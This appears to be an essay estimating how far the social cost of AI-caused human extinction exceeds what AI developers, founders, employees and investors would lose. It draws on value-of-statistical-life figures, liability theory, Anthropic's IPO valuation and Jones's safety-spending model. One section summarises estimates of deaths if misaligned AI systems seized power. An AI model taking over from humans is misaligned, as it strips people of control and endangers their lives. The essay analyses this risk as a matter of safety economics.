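# How far the social cost of human extinction exceeds what AI developers would lose

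## Private loss, social cost and the ratio between them

The social cost of human extinction is the total loss from the death of every human being. It includes the loss to people alive at the time and, on many moral views, to the people who would otherwise have lived later. Some researchers and industry figures think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause extinction. If it did, the company that built the system would be worth nothing, and its founders, staff and investors would die along with everyone else. Their private loss, meaning the company's value and their own lives, would be large by ordinary standards but tiny compared with the social cost. Economists have long worried about decisions in which the person taking a risk would bear only a small part of the damage.

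*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes a person who can either deploy the largest AI model to date or try to call the project off. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model would cause human extinction. She values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as her career, which would suffer badly if she called off the project. To her, the expected loss from deploying is therefore less than a tenth of her career, so she deploys if cancelling would damage her career by more than that. She need not be callous or misinformed to do this, because most of the loss from extinction would fall on other people.

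### Externalities

An externality is the part of an action's costs or benefits that falls on people other than the one who decides. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of a home owner near a smokestack. The factory's owner weighs wages and fuel against sales, but not the neighbour's worse air and higher medical bills, so the factory produces more, and emits more smoke, than it would if its owner had to pay for those too. Suppose the smoke does $1 million of harm a year, of which $50,000 falls on the owner, who lives in the same town. The private loss is $50,000, the social cost is $1 million, and the externality is the $950,000 difference. The ratio of social cost to private loss is 20.

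Economists have two classic remedies for externalities. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that polluters and their neighbours could bargain instead, but as Helbling explains, that requires clear property rights, low transaction costs and no serious uncertainty. None of these conditions holds for extinction. Eight billion people cannot negotiate with an AI laboratory, and neither can people who are not yet born. Pigou's tax requires no bargaining, but governments need an estimate of the harm to set it, which is one practical reason to attempt one.

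Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI. They argue that firms keep the gains from frontier development while society and later generations bear the risk, and that firms do not take this risk into account when deciding what to release. They also count people's fear and the cost of society's response to it, which people bear even if nothing goes wrong. Those costs are real, but they are not part of the cost of extinction.

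Extinction would harm the developers who caused it, whereas a textbook externality such as smoke harms only third parties. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build artificial general intelligence with a catastrophe that also strikes the racers. Each developer's private loss is therefore greater than zero, so the social cost can be expressed as a multiple of it.

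### Expected loss

Developers choose at most a chance of extinction. The usual measure of a chance of harm is the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5 million is an expected loss of $5,000.

If p is the probability of extinction, P the developer's private loss and S the social cost, then the developer's expected loss is pP and the expected social cost is pS. The ratio between them is S/P because p cancels, so we can compare the two even though experts disagree widely about p.

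The ratio also gives a rough idea of how far private and social judgment could differ. A developer who cares only about expected money and its own losses will release a model when the gain exceeds pP. If nobody else gained from the release, society would want it only when the gain exceeded pS. If S is 1,000 times P and the developer would accept a risk of up to 1 per cent, society should accept no more than 1 in 100,000. In reality customers gain too, which raises the socially acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for such gains by imagining a benevolent planner who decides for everyone. The planner would accept a one-off, immediate risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28 per cent. That limit applies to transformative AI as a whole, and the person in Katja Grace's example runs more than three times that risk on a single model.

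### The value of a statistical life

To compare deaths with profits, governments and economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

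The EPA's central estimate of the value of a statistical life is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. Its 1983 guidance gave a range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars, which suggests how uncertain these figures are. The EPA notes that they do not put a price on a particular person's certain death. Its rules typically cut a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, so a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is ten times the top of the the usual range. People will also often pay more for a measure that protects others as well as themselves, so a figure based only on what they would pay for their own safety is probably too low for an event that would also kill their children.

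### The accounting

With these pieces the whole comparison fits in two lines:

S = V × (N + wF)

M = S / P

N is the number of people alive when the catastrophe happens, about 8.3 billion in 2026. F is the expected number of people who would have lived later without extinction. The weight w is how much preventing one of those future lives counts relative to the death of one person alive now. V is the value of a statistical life, which converts the count into money. P is what the person or firm deciding on the risk would lose, and the multiplier M is the social cost divided by P.

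Only N, the number of people alive today, is close to a plain matter of fact. Estimates of V, the value of a statistical life, vary by study and agency. F, the number of future people, depends on how long humanity would otherwise last and how many people would live in each century, which nobody knows. The choice of w, the weight given to future people, is a moral dispute. On the total view, additional good lives make the world better, and on person-affecting views they do not. Even a small w can matter a great deal. If F were a hundred times N, a w of 0.01 would double the social cost compared with a w of zero.

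The formula has no separate term for houses, factories or savings, because the amount people would pay to stay alive already reflects the enjoyment they expect from their wealth, and property has no value once everyone is dead.

Lawyers were making this kind of calculation before it came up in the debate about AI. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) considers how a court should treat a request to stop a particle collider that some feared might destroy the Earth. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had used a lower value per life for very remote risks, reasoning that people's willingness to pay falls faster than the risk does and may reach zero. Johnson answers that the value of a life does not change with the probability of losing it, and multiplies $5 million by a world population of six billion to get $30 quadrillion. To include future lives, he instead values each year of human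 life at $129,000, for six billion people over all the years the Earth has left. This adds up to about $774 trillion a year, so the second total exceeds the first in under forty years. Posner may well be right about how people behave when a risk is one in many millions, but his discount seems unlikely to apply to a risk of 1 per cent.

P depends on who counts as "the developer", because several parties have different things to lose. The firm would lose its value as a business. A founder would lose their life and a fortune, an employee their life, salary and perhaps some stock, and an outside shareholder their life and entire portfolio, including their shares in the firm. The social cost is the same in each case, so the multiplier is larger for those with less to lose. For example, a salaried engineer who argues for a release has a higher multiplier than the founder who approves it. P also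 depends on what the board of directors takes into account. If the directors consider only the company's interests, they leave their own deaths out of P.

### Extinction, near-total catastrophe and disempowerment

All this applies to extinction in the strict sense, with no survivors and no recovery. A catastrophe that killed most people but left survivors who could rebuild would take almost as many present lives but leave much of F intact. Under permanent disempowerment, in which AI systems took control for good, people might go on living for a very long time, in numbers and conditions that nobody can predict, and w and F would be poor measures of the loss.

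Surveys of AI researchers often combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who got the general version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The median was 10 per cent for a version about human inability to control AI systems, and 5 per cent for one limited to the next hundred years. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, has since put the same question to 241 language models.

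O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to the question for a different reason. They think asking for a probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. In their own survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give catastrophe a 5 per cent probability and still worry most about misuse next year. Neither result is a probability of extinction alone.

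In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to distinguish the outcomes by estimating what would happen to people if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He guesses a 25 per cent chance that every human would die as a result within 300 years. In the remaining cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which brings the expected total to roughly half of everyone alive. His main reason for not going higher is that keeping humans alive would take such systems very few resources, so even a slight motive to do so might be enough. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so his estimates deserve limited weight. But if the survey's 5 per cent referred entirely to takeover, his guess would imply a 1.25 per cent chance of extinction, and multiplying S by the full 5 per cent would overstate the expected loss from extinction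 by a factor of four. The multiplier would stay the same, because p cancels out of it.

### Leigh's Giblin Lecture

The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) is the text of the Giblin Lecture that Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, gave at the University of Tasmania in May 2026. Leigh's complaint is that his profession has studied recessions, wars and pandemics at length and has largely neglected the one disaster without a recovery. He starts from a standard measure of welfare over time and adds a survival term:

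W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) s(t) dt

Here c(t) is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing people get from it, ρ is the rate at which we discount the future, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The survival term s(t) equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. In an ordinary disaster, consumption drops for some years and then recovers. After extinction, s(t) stays at 0, so no later period adds anything to the sum.

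The central claim of Leigh's lecture is that the marginal social benefit of mitigation, meaning the benefit to everyone of a little more effort to reduce the risk, exceeds the marginal private benefit. If a safety measure lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, the developer gains a millionth of its private loss, P, and everyone together gains a millionth of the social cost, S. The multiplier M is the ratio of S to P. Leigh writes that firms and states "bear only a fraction of the downside", and M is the reciprocal of that fraction. He argues that the social benefit is larger but does not estimate the ratio.

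He names five forces that widen the gap between private loss and social cost. The first is that future generations cannot vote, bargain, sue or buy insurance against extinction, which he calls an intergenerational externality. The second is that survival is a global public good. A country that pays for safer laboratories protects all the others for free, so each has reason to wait for someone else to pay. The third is an innovation externality, because dangerous capability brings profits and strategic advantage while much of the benefit of defensive work goes to rivals and later generations. The fourth is uncertainty. The yearly chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, and insurers have records of past fires to work from, but extinction has no such record and the official estimate may be too low. The fifth is the politics of prevention. When prevention succeeds nothing happens, so governments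 get little credit for it.

Uncertainty and politics seem out of place in this list. A bad estimate of p could be too high or too low, would mislead a benevolent planner as easily as a firm, and changes neither S nor P. Weak political rewards help explain why governments have not closed the gap, but they do not create it. The intergenerational externality does belong, though only for those who give future lives some weight, as Leigh acknowledges. Someone who sets w at zero can drop it and keep the public-goods and innovation arguments, because it is still true that only a handful of the world's 8.3 billion people decide on a release.

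## What developers and their investors stand to lose

The private loss P is easiest to estimate for a company, because the law limits how much its owners can lose. It is harder to estimate for a founder or an engineer, because they would lose their lives as well as their money.

### Limited liability

Shareholders in a limited company can lose only the value of their shares. Someone who bought 100 shares in the AI developer Anthropic at $83 each when it joined the stock market in November 2026 paid $8,300. If Anthropic caused a disaster and went bankrupt, those shares would be worthless, but nobody could take the buyer's house to cover the company's debts. Partners in an ordinary partnership, by contrast, are liable for its debts with everything they own.

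This rule lets people invest in businesses they do not run, and large companies could hardly exist without it. It also shifts some losses from shareholders to everyone who deals with the company. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900.9 billion on computing, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, a guide that draws on the company's final prospectus (the document a company must give to people buying its shares). At least $110 billion of that would go to Amazon and about $121.3 billion to Google. The company held $131.65 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. If it failed, the suppliers could claim whatever was left in the company, but its shareholders would not owe them the rest.

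The same goes for the victims of an accident. Once their claims exceed what the company is worth, further deaths cost its shareholders nothing.

### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant who cannot pay what a court awards is "judgment-proof". Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out what this does to safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his model a firm spends an amount x on precautions, and p(x), the probability of an accident, falls as x rises. The accident would do harm H. Society is best off when the firm minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm:

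x + p(x)H

But a firm whose assets A are smaller than H can pay only A, so it minimises:

x + p(x)A

The firm would lose less from extinction (A) than society would (H), so each cut in the probability of extinction is worth less to the firm than to society, and the firm spends too little on precautions.

Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, and a $300,000 safety system would lower its probability from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The system would prevent $1 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a firm with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the system would reduce its expected loss by only $100,000, and the firm would not buy it. The firm would need assets of at least $30 million before the system paid for itself.

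That example assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Buying the system then removes its whole expected liability, which is 2 per cent of its assets, so the purchase is worthwhile once the firm has $15 million. Shavell concluded that negligence rules work better than strict liability when defendants have limited assets, though they too fail if the assets are small enough. He also found that judgment-proof firms do too much of the dangerous activity and have too little reason to buy liability insurance, since it would partly cover damages they could never pay themselves.

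Extinction is an extreme case of this. Even a firm with unlimited assets would pay no damages, because no one would be alive to sue or to hear the case. The firm would still lose its own value, P.

### How much Anthropic is worth

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes it as the first company to go public whose only business is frontier AI models. Its share price is therefore unusually good evidence of what an AI developer has to lose.

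Most news reports said that the listing raised $81.3 billion, from 980 million shares at $83 each. Anthropic (2026) gave a larger total when the sale closed, because the banks running it had used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the public offering to $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google and Nvidia, also bought $26.0 billion of stock privately at the same price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion. Buyers paid these sums for a small part of the company, and the public offering covered only about 6 per cent of its shares.

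Published valuations of Anthropic conflict. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, Newsweek, 2026) puts the company's value at over $2 trillion at one point on the first day of trading and $1.27 trillion by the close, which would be a fall of more than a third. But the share price fell only about 15 per cent, from a peak of $114.99 to a close of $97.17, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Newsweek's two valuations must be based on different numbers of shares.

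The final prospectus supports two counts. There were to be 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the sale, or about 18.14 billion on a "fully diluted" basis, which adds stock options, restricted stock and other promises of future shares. Multiplying each by the share price gives:

| Share price | 13.22 billion outstanding | 18.14 billion fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
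| $97.17 (first-day close) | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| $114.99 (first-day high) | $1.52 trillion | $2.09 trillion |

Newsweek's $2 trillion figure is possible only with the fully diluted share count. Its $1.27 trillion figure matches the closing price multiplied by 13.09 billion, the number of outstanding shares that *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (Singh, 2026) cites from an earlier version of the prospectus. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) reports $2.01 trillion at the opening price of $111.50 and roughly $1.75 trillion at the close, both of which fit the fully diluted count.

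For P, the fully diluted count of 18.14 billion shares is the better one because someone holds a claim on each of them, and extinction would wipe out employees' stock options as well as existing shares. Employees would have to pay an average of $2.91 each to turn about 1.8 billion options into shares, which reduces the total by only about $5 billion. Anthropic was therefore worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and somewhat more after a day's trading. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that investors had expected $2 trillion over the summer, so the second digit of the estimate is quite uncertain.

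Most of that value depends on expected future profits. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Bercea notes that people who bought at $83 faced an immediate "dilution" of $73.30 a share, so each share had only $9.70 of net tangible assets behind it, or roughly $130 billion across the company. At $10 million per death, the value of a statistical life in the EPA's example, $130 billion would compensate the families of about 13,000 people. The full $1.5 trillion would cover 150,000 deaths, but a court could not collect that much, because a company that had killed so many people would no longer be worth $1.5 trillion.

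OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has no market price yet. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. A private funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion. That figure may be badly out of date, since Anthropic's private valuation that May, $965 billion, was well below what the market paid six months later.

Some AI developers belong to larger companies, and for them P is larger than the value of the AI business. SpaceX, which was worth about $1.95 trillion in November, makes rockets as well as AI models. Its rocket business could survive the failure of its AI business, but not human extinction. Anthropic's investors would also lose more than their stakes. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's outstanding stock, worth about $160 billion at the offer price. If Anthropic went bankrupt, Amazon would lose at most that amount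 on its stake, whereas extinction would also end the rest of Amazon.

### Existential risk in the prospectus

US law requires companies to tell prospective shareholders what could go wrong with their investment. In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would handle the possibility of ending civilisation. Anthropic's IPO filing, published the next month, said that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused them, turned them into weapons or gave them a lot of autonomy. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing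 outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

The company also acknowledges that people inside it share the concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also cites chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity.

Most of the harms in the filing come with a consequence for the business. For instance, if the models improve faster than the company's safety measures, this could lead to accidents, new regulation and damage to its reputation. Anthropic adds that a serious accident at a rival could also hurt it, through a public backlash against the whole industry. Some of these private costs could be large, but all of them depend on survivors to write the regulations, bring the lawsuits and stop buying the product. After extinction, P for the firm is therefore its value alone, with no fines or lost sales to add.

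Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic lists AI's risks to its shareholders but leaves out the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of AI harms with the charity Oxfam. Its 103 entries so far include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label disturbing content. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to people like these. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which commits it to balancing shareholders' interests against the public's, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects.

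This seems right as a description of the prospectus, and it matches the difference between P and S quite closely, but it is a little unfair as a criticism because a prospectus is meant to inform investors. Chakravorti also argues that shareholders should care about the missing harms because they could one day bear the cost. That may be true when a worker loses skills by relying on AI or a customer sues, but it is not true of extinction, because nobody would be left to demand payment.

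Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the filing understates the danger even to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company treats the problem of controlling its models as fairly ordinary. He suspects that Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The risk section is 93 pages long, but most of it concerns other things.

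### Insurance

Insurance might help with the judgment-proof problem. A firm that cannot pay for a disaster could buy coverage from an insurer that can, which would give the insurer a reason to demand precautions. LawAI, a legal research group, gives the example of fire insurance. Fireproofing a house also protects the houses next door. The owner has little reason to care about those houses, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on all of them, so it can afford to reward precautions that individual owners would skip.

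Anthropic told investors that insurance may not work for AI. A catastrophic accident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. Insurers have struggled even with much smaller claims. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and some of the money was to come from its own funds, according to the Financial Times. Semafor cites that report as a sign that insurers lack the capacity to cover AI companies' risks. Many insurers are now leaving the market. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April 2026 report that US state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

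More insurance capacity would help with accidents that people survive, but no amount would help with extinction. Insurers have their own version of the judgment-proof problem, because they would pay no claims after extinction. Premiums are based on expected claims, so the fair price of extinction cover is zero, and a policy at that price would give a developer no reason to be careful.

### Why a founder's life and fortune cannot be added together

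A company's directors might count a loss of no more than $1.5 trillion, but the people who make its decisions would also die. At Anthropic, the most important of these people are the seven founders. They jointly control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, although a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the majority of the board. Cameron reports that each founder's fortune rose above $20 billion with the listing. Together they sold about 23.6 million shares in the offering for nearly $2 billion, or $280 million each if they sold equal amounts. They would keep that cash if Anthropic went bankrupt, but it would be of no use to them if everyone died.

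Adding the value of a life, say $10 million, to a fortune of $20 billion is the wrong way to calculate a founder's P, for two reasons. First, the $10 million is based on what ordinary Americans would pay for safety, and a billionaire could pay far more. Second, the sum counts the fortune twice, because money is worth nothing to the dead and the value of a life therefore already includes it.

Share prices are therefore also a poor measure of the cost of extinction. Suppose an investor believes Amodei's estimate and thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance that everyone will die. If they care only about money, they have no reason to value the shares 10 per cent lower, because if everyone died, the proceeds of any other investment would be useless to them too. The $1.5 trillion is a fair measure of what the company would lose on paper, but its owners would be dead and would not experience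 that loss.

A better approach is to ask how much a founder would pay to remove the risk. Imagine a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and a founder with $20 billion who could make it go away by paying. They should be willing to pay at least 1 per cent of their fortune, or $200 million. The alternative is a 1 per cent chance of losing the entire fortune, which is the same loss on average, and of dying as well. Dividing $200 million by 1 per cent gives a P of at least $20 billion. (The argument is weaker for ordinary deaths, since a rich person who dies can leave the money to their children or to charity. Extinction leaves no heirs.)

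P also has an upper limit, because nobody can pay more than they have. Giving up all $20 billion to remove a 1 per cent risk of death would imply a P of $2 trillion, but hardly anyone would choose certain poverty over a 99 per cent chance of carrying on as before. A tenth of the fortune seems more plausible. A founder with $18 billion lives much like one with $20 billion, so giving up $2 billion may be a modest sacrifice, and it would make P $200 billion. The tenth is only a guess, and without evidence of what billionaires pay for their safety, it is hard to do better than a range of $20 billion to $200 billion.

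P depends on the size of the risk. If extinction were certain and a founder could pay to prevent it, P could not exceed the $20 billion they own. For tiny risks, P could exceed $200 billion, just as the value of a statistical life far exceeds most people's savings.

### Employees, small shareholders and families

Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and over 1.1 billion other share awards, worth more than $270 billion at the first day's closing price. That averages about $51 million for each of some 5,300 staff, but the average is misleading because early employees hold so much of the total. Cameron cites an estimate that 600 early employees have more than $100 million and up to 2,800 have more than $10 million. A typical employee therefore has roughly $10 million in stock. If they would give up between 1 and 10 per cent of it to remove a 1 per cent risk, their P is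 between $10 million and $100 million.

Most of a small outside shareholder's loss is their own life, valued at about $10 million, so an investor with 100 Anthropic shares has almost the same P as someone with none.

Almost everyone would also lose people they love. The extra they would pay to protect their families belongs in P, because the person deciding bears that loss. Someone who would pay as much for each of four relatives as for themselves has a P of about $50 million instead of $10 million. But all the payments come from the same person's wealth. If a founder would give a tenth of their fortune for their own safety, covering four relatives at the same rate would bring the total to half, a noticeably larger sacrifice. The $200 billion at the top of the founder's range is therefore best read as covering the family too, as is the $100 million for employees.

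Concern for the other eight billion people may change what a founder decides, but their deaths are losses to the people who die rather than to the founder. Counting those deaths in P would eliminate the gap between private loss and social cost by definition.

The figures below overlap because the company's $1.5 trillion includes the founders' and employees' stock, so adding them up would count that stock twice. The three ranges for individuals assume a risk of around 1 per cent or less.

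| Who decides | What they would lose | Private loss (P) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as a company | Its whole market value, with no lives counted | About $1.5 trillion |
| A co-founder | Life, family and a fortune of about $20 billion | $20 billion to $200 billion |
| A typical Anthropic employee | Life, family and about $10 million in stock | $10 million to $100 million |
| A small outside shareholder | Life, family and savings | $10 million to $50 million |

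## The cost to people alive today

If future lives get no weight, the social cost of extinction is V × N, the value of a statistical life multiplied by the roughly 8.3 billion people alive. Even someone who thinks it would not matter if later generations never existed can accept this part of the loss. Every $1 million in V adds $8.3 quadrillion to the total. (A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.)

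### Official values and the total

US agencies currently value a statistical life at about $14 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department kept the same method, so the increase reflects inflation and higher incomes, not new evidence about what people will pay for safety. The Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). That range alone would put the cost of extinction between $55 quadrillion and $178 quadrillion.

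These values are for Americans, who are much richer than most of the people extinction would kill. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a worldwide figure in *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*. The average across the studies it collected was $5.5 million, but the people in those studies had higher incomes than the world average, so the OECD scaled the figure down in proportion to income, to $2.7 million in 2022 dollars. It recommends raising the figure each year for inflation and economic growth, which probably makes the 2026 equivalent a little over $3 million.

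The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, which gives a sense of how large these totals are:

| Value of a statistical life (V) | Origin | V × N | Years of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Round figure | $8.3 quadrillion | 70 |
| $2.7 million | OECD, world average | $22 quadrillion | 190 |
| $10 million | Round figure | $83 quadrillion | 690 |
| $14.2 million | US Department of Transportation | $118 quadrillion | 980 |

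The last column also equals V divided by average income, because N appears in both the total and world output. The OECD's figure is about 190 times average world income. The American figure is fairly similar, at about 165 times average American income. The total reaches nearly a thousand years of output only if we apply the American figure to everyone, which assumes that people in poor countries can pay as much for safety as Americans can.

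None of these figures distinguishes children from adults. In 2024 the US consumer safety agency told its analysts to double V for children, but withdrew that guidance in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Children are nearly a third of the world's population, so doubling V for them would add nearly a third to the cost of extinction. The OECD thinks the evidence is too weak to justify different values by age.

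### Posner's $600 trillion

Richard Posner, the judge who discounted the value of life for very remote risks, reached a far smaller total. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, about five years of today's world output. A hostile review in Mises Daily called this figure an unintentional reductio ad absurdum of this kind of economics. Roughly 6 billion people were alive when he wrote, so that is at most $100,000 per person.

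Posner valued lives much more highly when he discussed a smaller disaster. Reason magazine reported that, in a talk about the book, he considered a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans. He multiplied 100 million by $7 million, added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, and got $1 quadrillion. His two figures imply that the deaths of 100 million Americans would be worse than human extinction.

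That cannot be right, which supports Johnson's objection that the value of a life does not depend on the probability of losing it. If the value did depend on it, the multiplier would also be harder to calculate, because S would depend on p and p would no longer cancel.

According to an article reposted on the blog Afflictor, Posner also multiplied the value of life by an estimate of the Earth's future population and got $336 quadrillion. That figure includes people not yet born, so it is not comparable with the totals in the table.

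### Jones's model of how much to spend

A total in the quadrillions is hard to use. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks a more practical question: if people care only about their own lives, how much of their income should they spend to make extinction by AI less likely? In his 2024 paper he weighed economic growth against extinction, but here he assumes that companies will develop the technology.

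Jones starts with Covid-19. In 2020, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, largely by cutting back on economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Jones does not argue that 4 per cent was the right amount. But many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, and nobody spends anything close to that share of GDP on reducing it. He also calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than American GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over ten or twenty years, that would be 5 to 10 per cent of income a year, provided the money removed the risk.

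The model allows for the possibility that it would not. Everyone in it is identical, and they decide together how much to spend on safety over a period of years. At the end of the period extinction either happens or does not. Money spent on safety is money they cannot consume, so they should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. This gives:

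s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income they spend on safety, δ is the remaining risk of extinction, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Average American consumption was $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1 per cent and an elasticity of 0.01, which Jones considers a low guess, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

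For a fuller answer he has to specify how the risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

In Jones's baseline, the risk with no spending, δ₀, is 1 per cent. The share of it that money could remove, φ, is one half, so even unlimited spending would leave a risk of 0.5 per cent. Total spending is Nx, the number of people multiplied by what each of them pays, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones chooses α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. In slides from August 2025, he describes this as a fall from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

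Lives are worth so much in the model that people should still spend a lot on safety, even if that seems a poor return on a year's GDP. The baseline period is ten years. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left by the end of it, so Jones reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting at 1 per cent a year, this is worth about 120 years of consumption. Removing half of a 1 per cent risk is therefore worth 0.5 per cent of 120 years, or 60 per cent of one year's income.

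Solving the model gives a baseline result of 15.8 per cent of GDP, every year for ten years. For the United States that would be roughly $4.7 trillion a year, and it would lower the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
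| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Twenty years until the danger instead of ten | 10.2% |

More effective spending lowers the best share from 15.8 to 12.5 per cent, because people can buy most of the available safety for less.

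The result depends heavily on how well safety spending works. The elasticity was 0.01 in the quick version of the formula but is 0.275 in the baseline solution, more than 27 times as high. That accounts for most of the difference between 1.8 and 15.8 per cent. Nobody has data on how much safety research reduces the chance of extinction, so it is hard to say which value is closer to the truth. The best amount to spend would be zero if spending were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, or if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent.

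### The 15.8 per cent and the 8.1 per cent

Jones deals with this uncertainty by solving the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random. These include the initial risk (0 to 2 per cent), the removable share (0 to 100 per cent) and the value of life ($5 million to $15 million). The best amount averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. It is zero in about a third of the simulations and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of them.

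People often confuse this average with the baseline result. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), for instance, gives Jones's conclusion as 1 to 8 per cent of GDP and leaves out the 15.8 per cent. Jones is partly to blame, because in his conclusion he describes the baseline assumptions and then says that the best amount is "more than 8%". The baseline result of 15.8 per cent is the best amount if his central guesses are all correct. The average of 8.1 per cent is lower mainly because it includes the many simulations where the risk is tiny or money cannot do much about it.

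Neither should be taken as a budget. A more modest claim in the August slides, that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP (about $100 billion a year), seems much safer. The best amount to spend was at least that large in about two-thirds of the simulations.

All these figures describe what people should agree to pay together. Someone who spent 15.8 per cent of their income on AI safety while nobody else did would barely lower the risk. Jones notes that the actions of AI laboratories have "huge externalities" and suggests that one possible response is to tax the chips they use.

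### Lashkari's discussion

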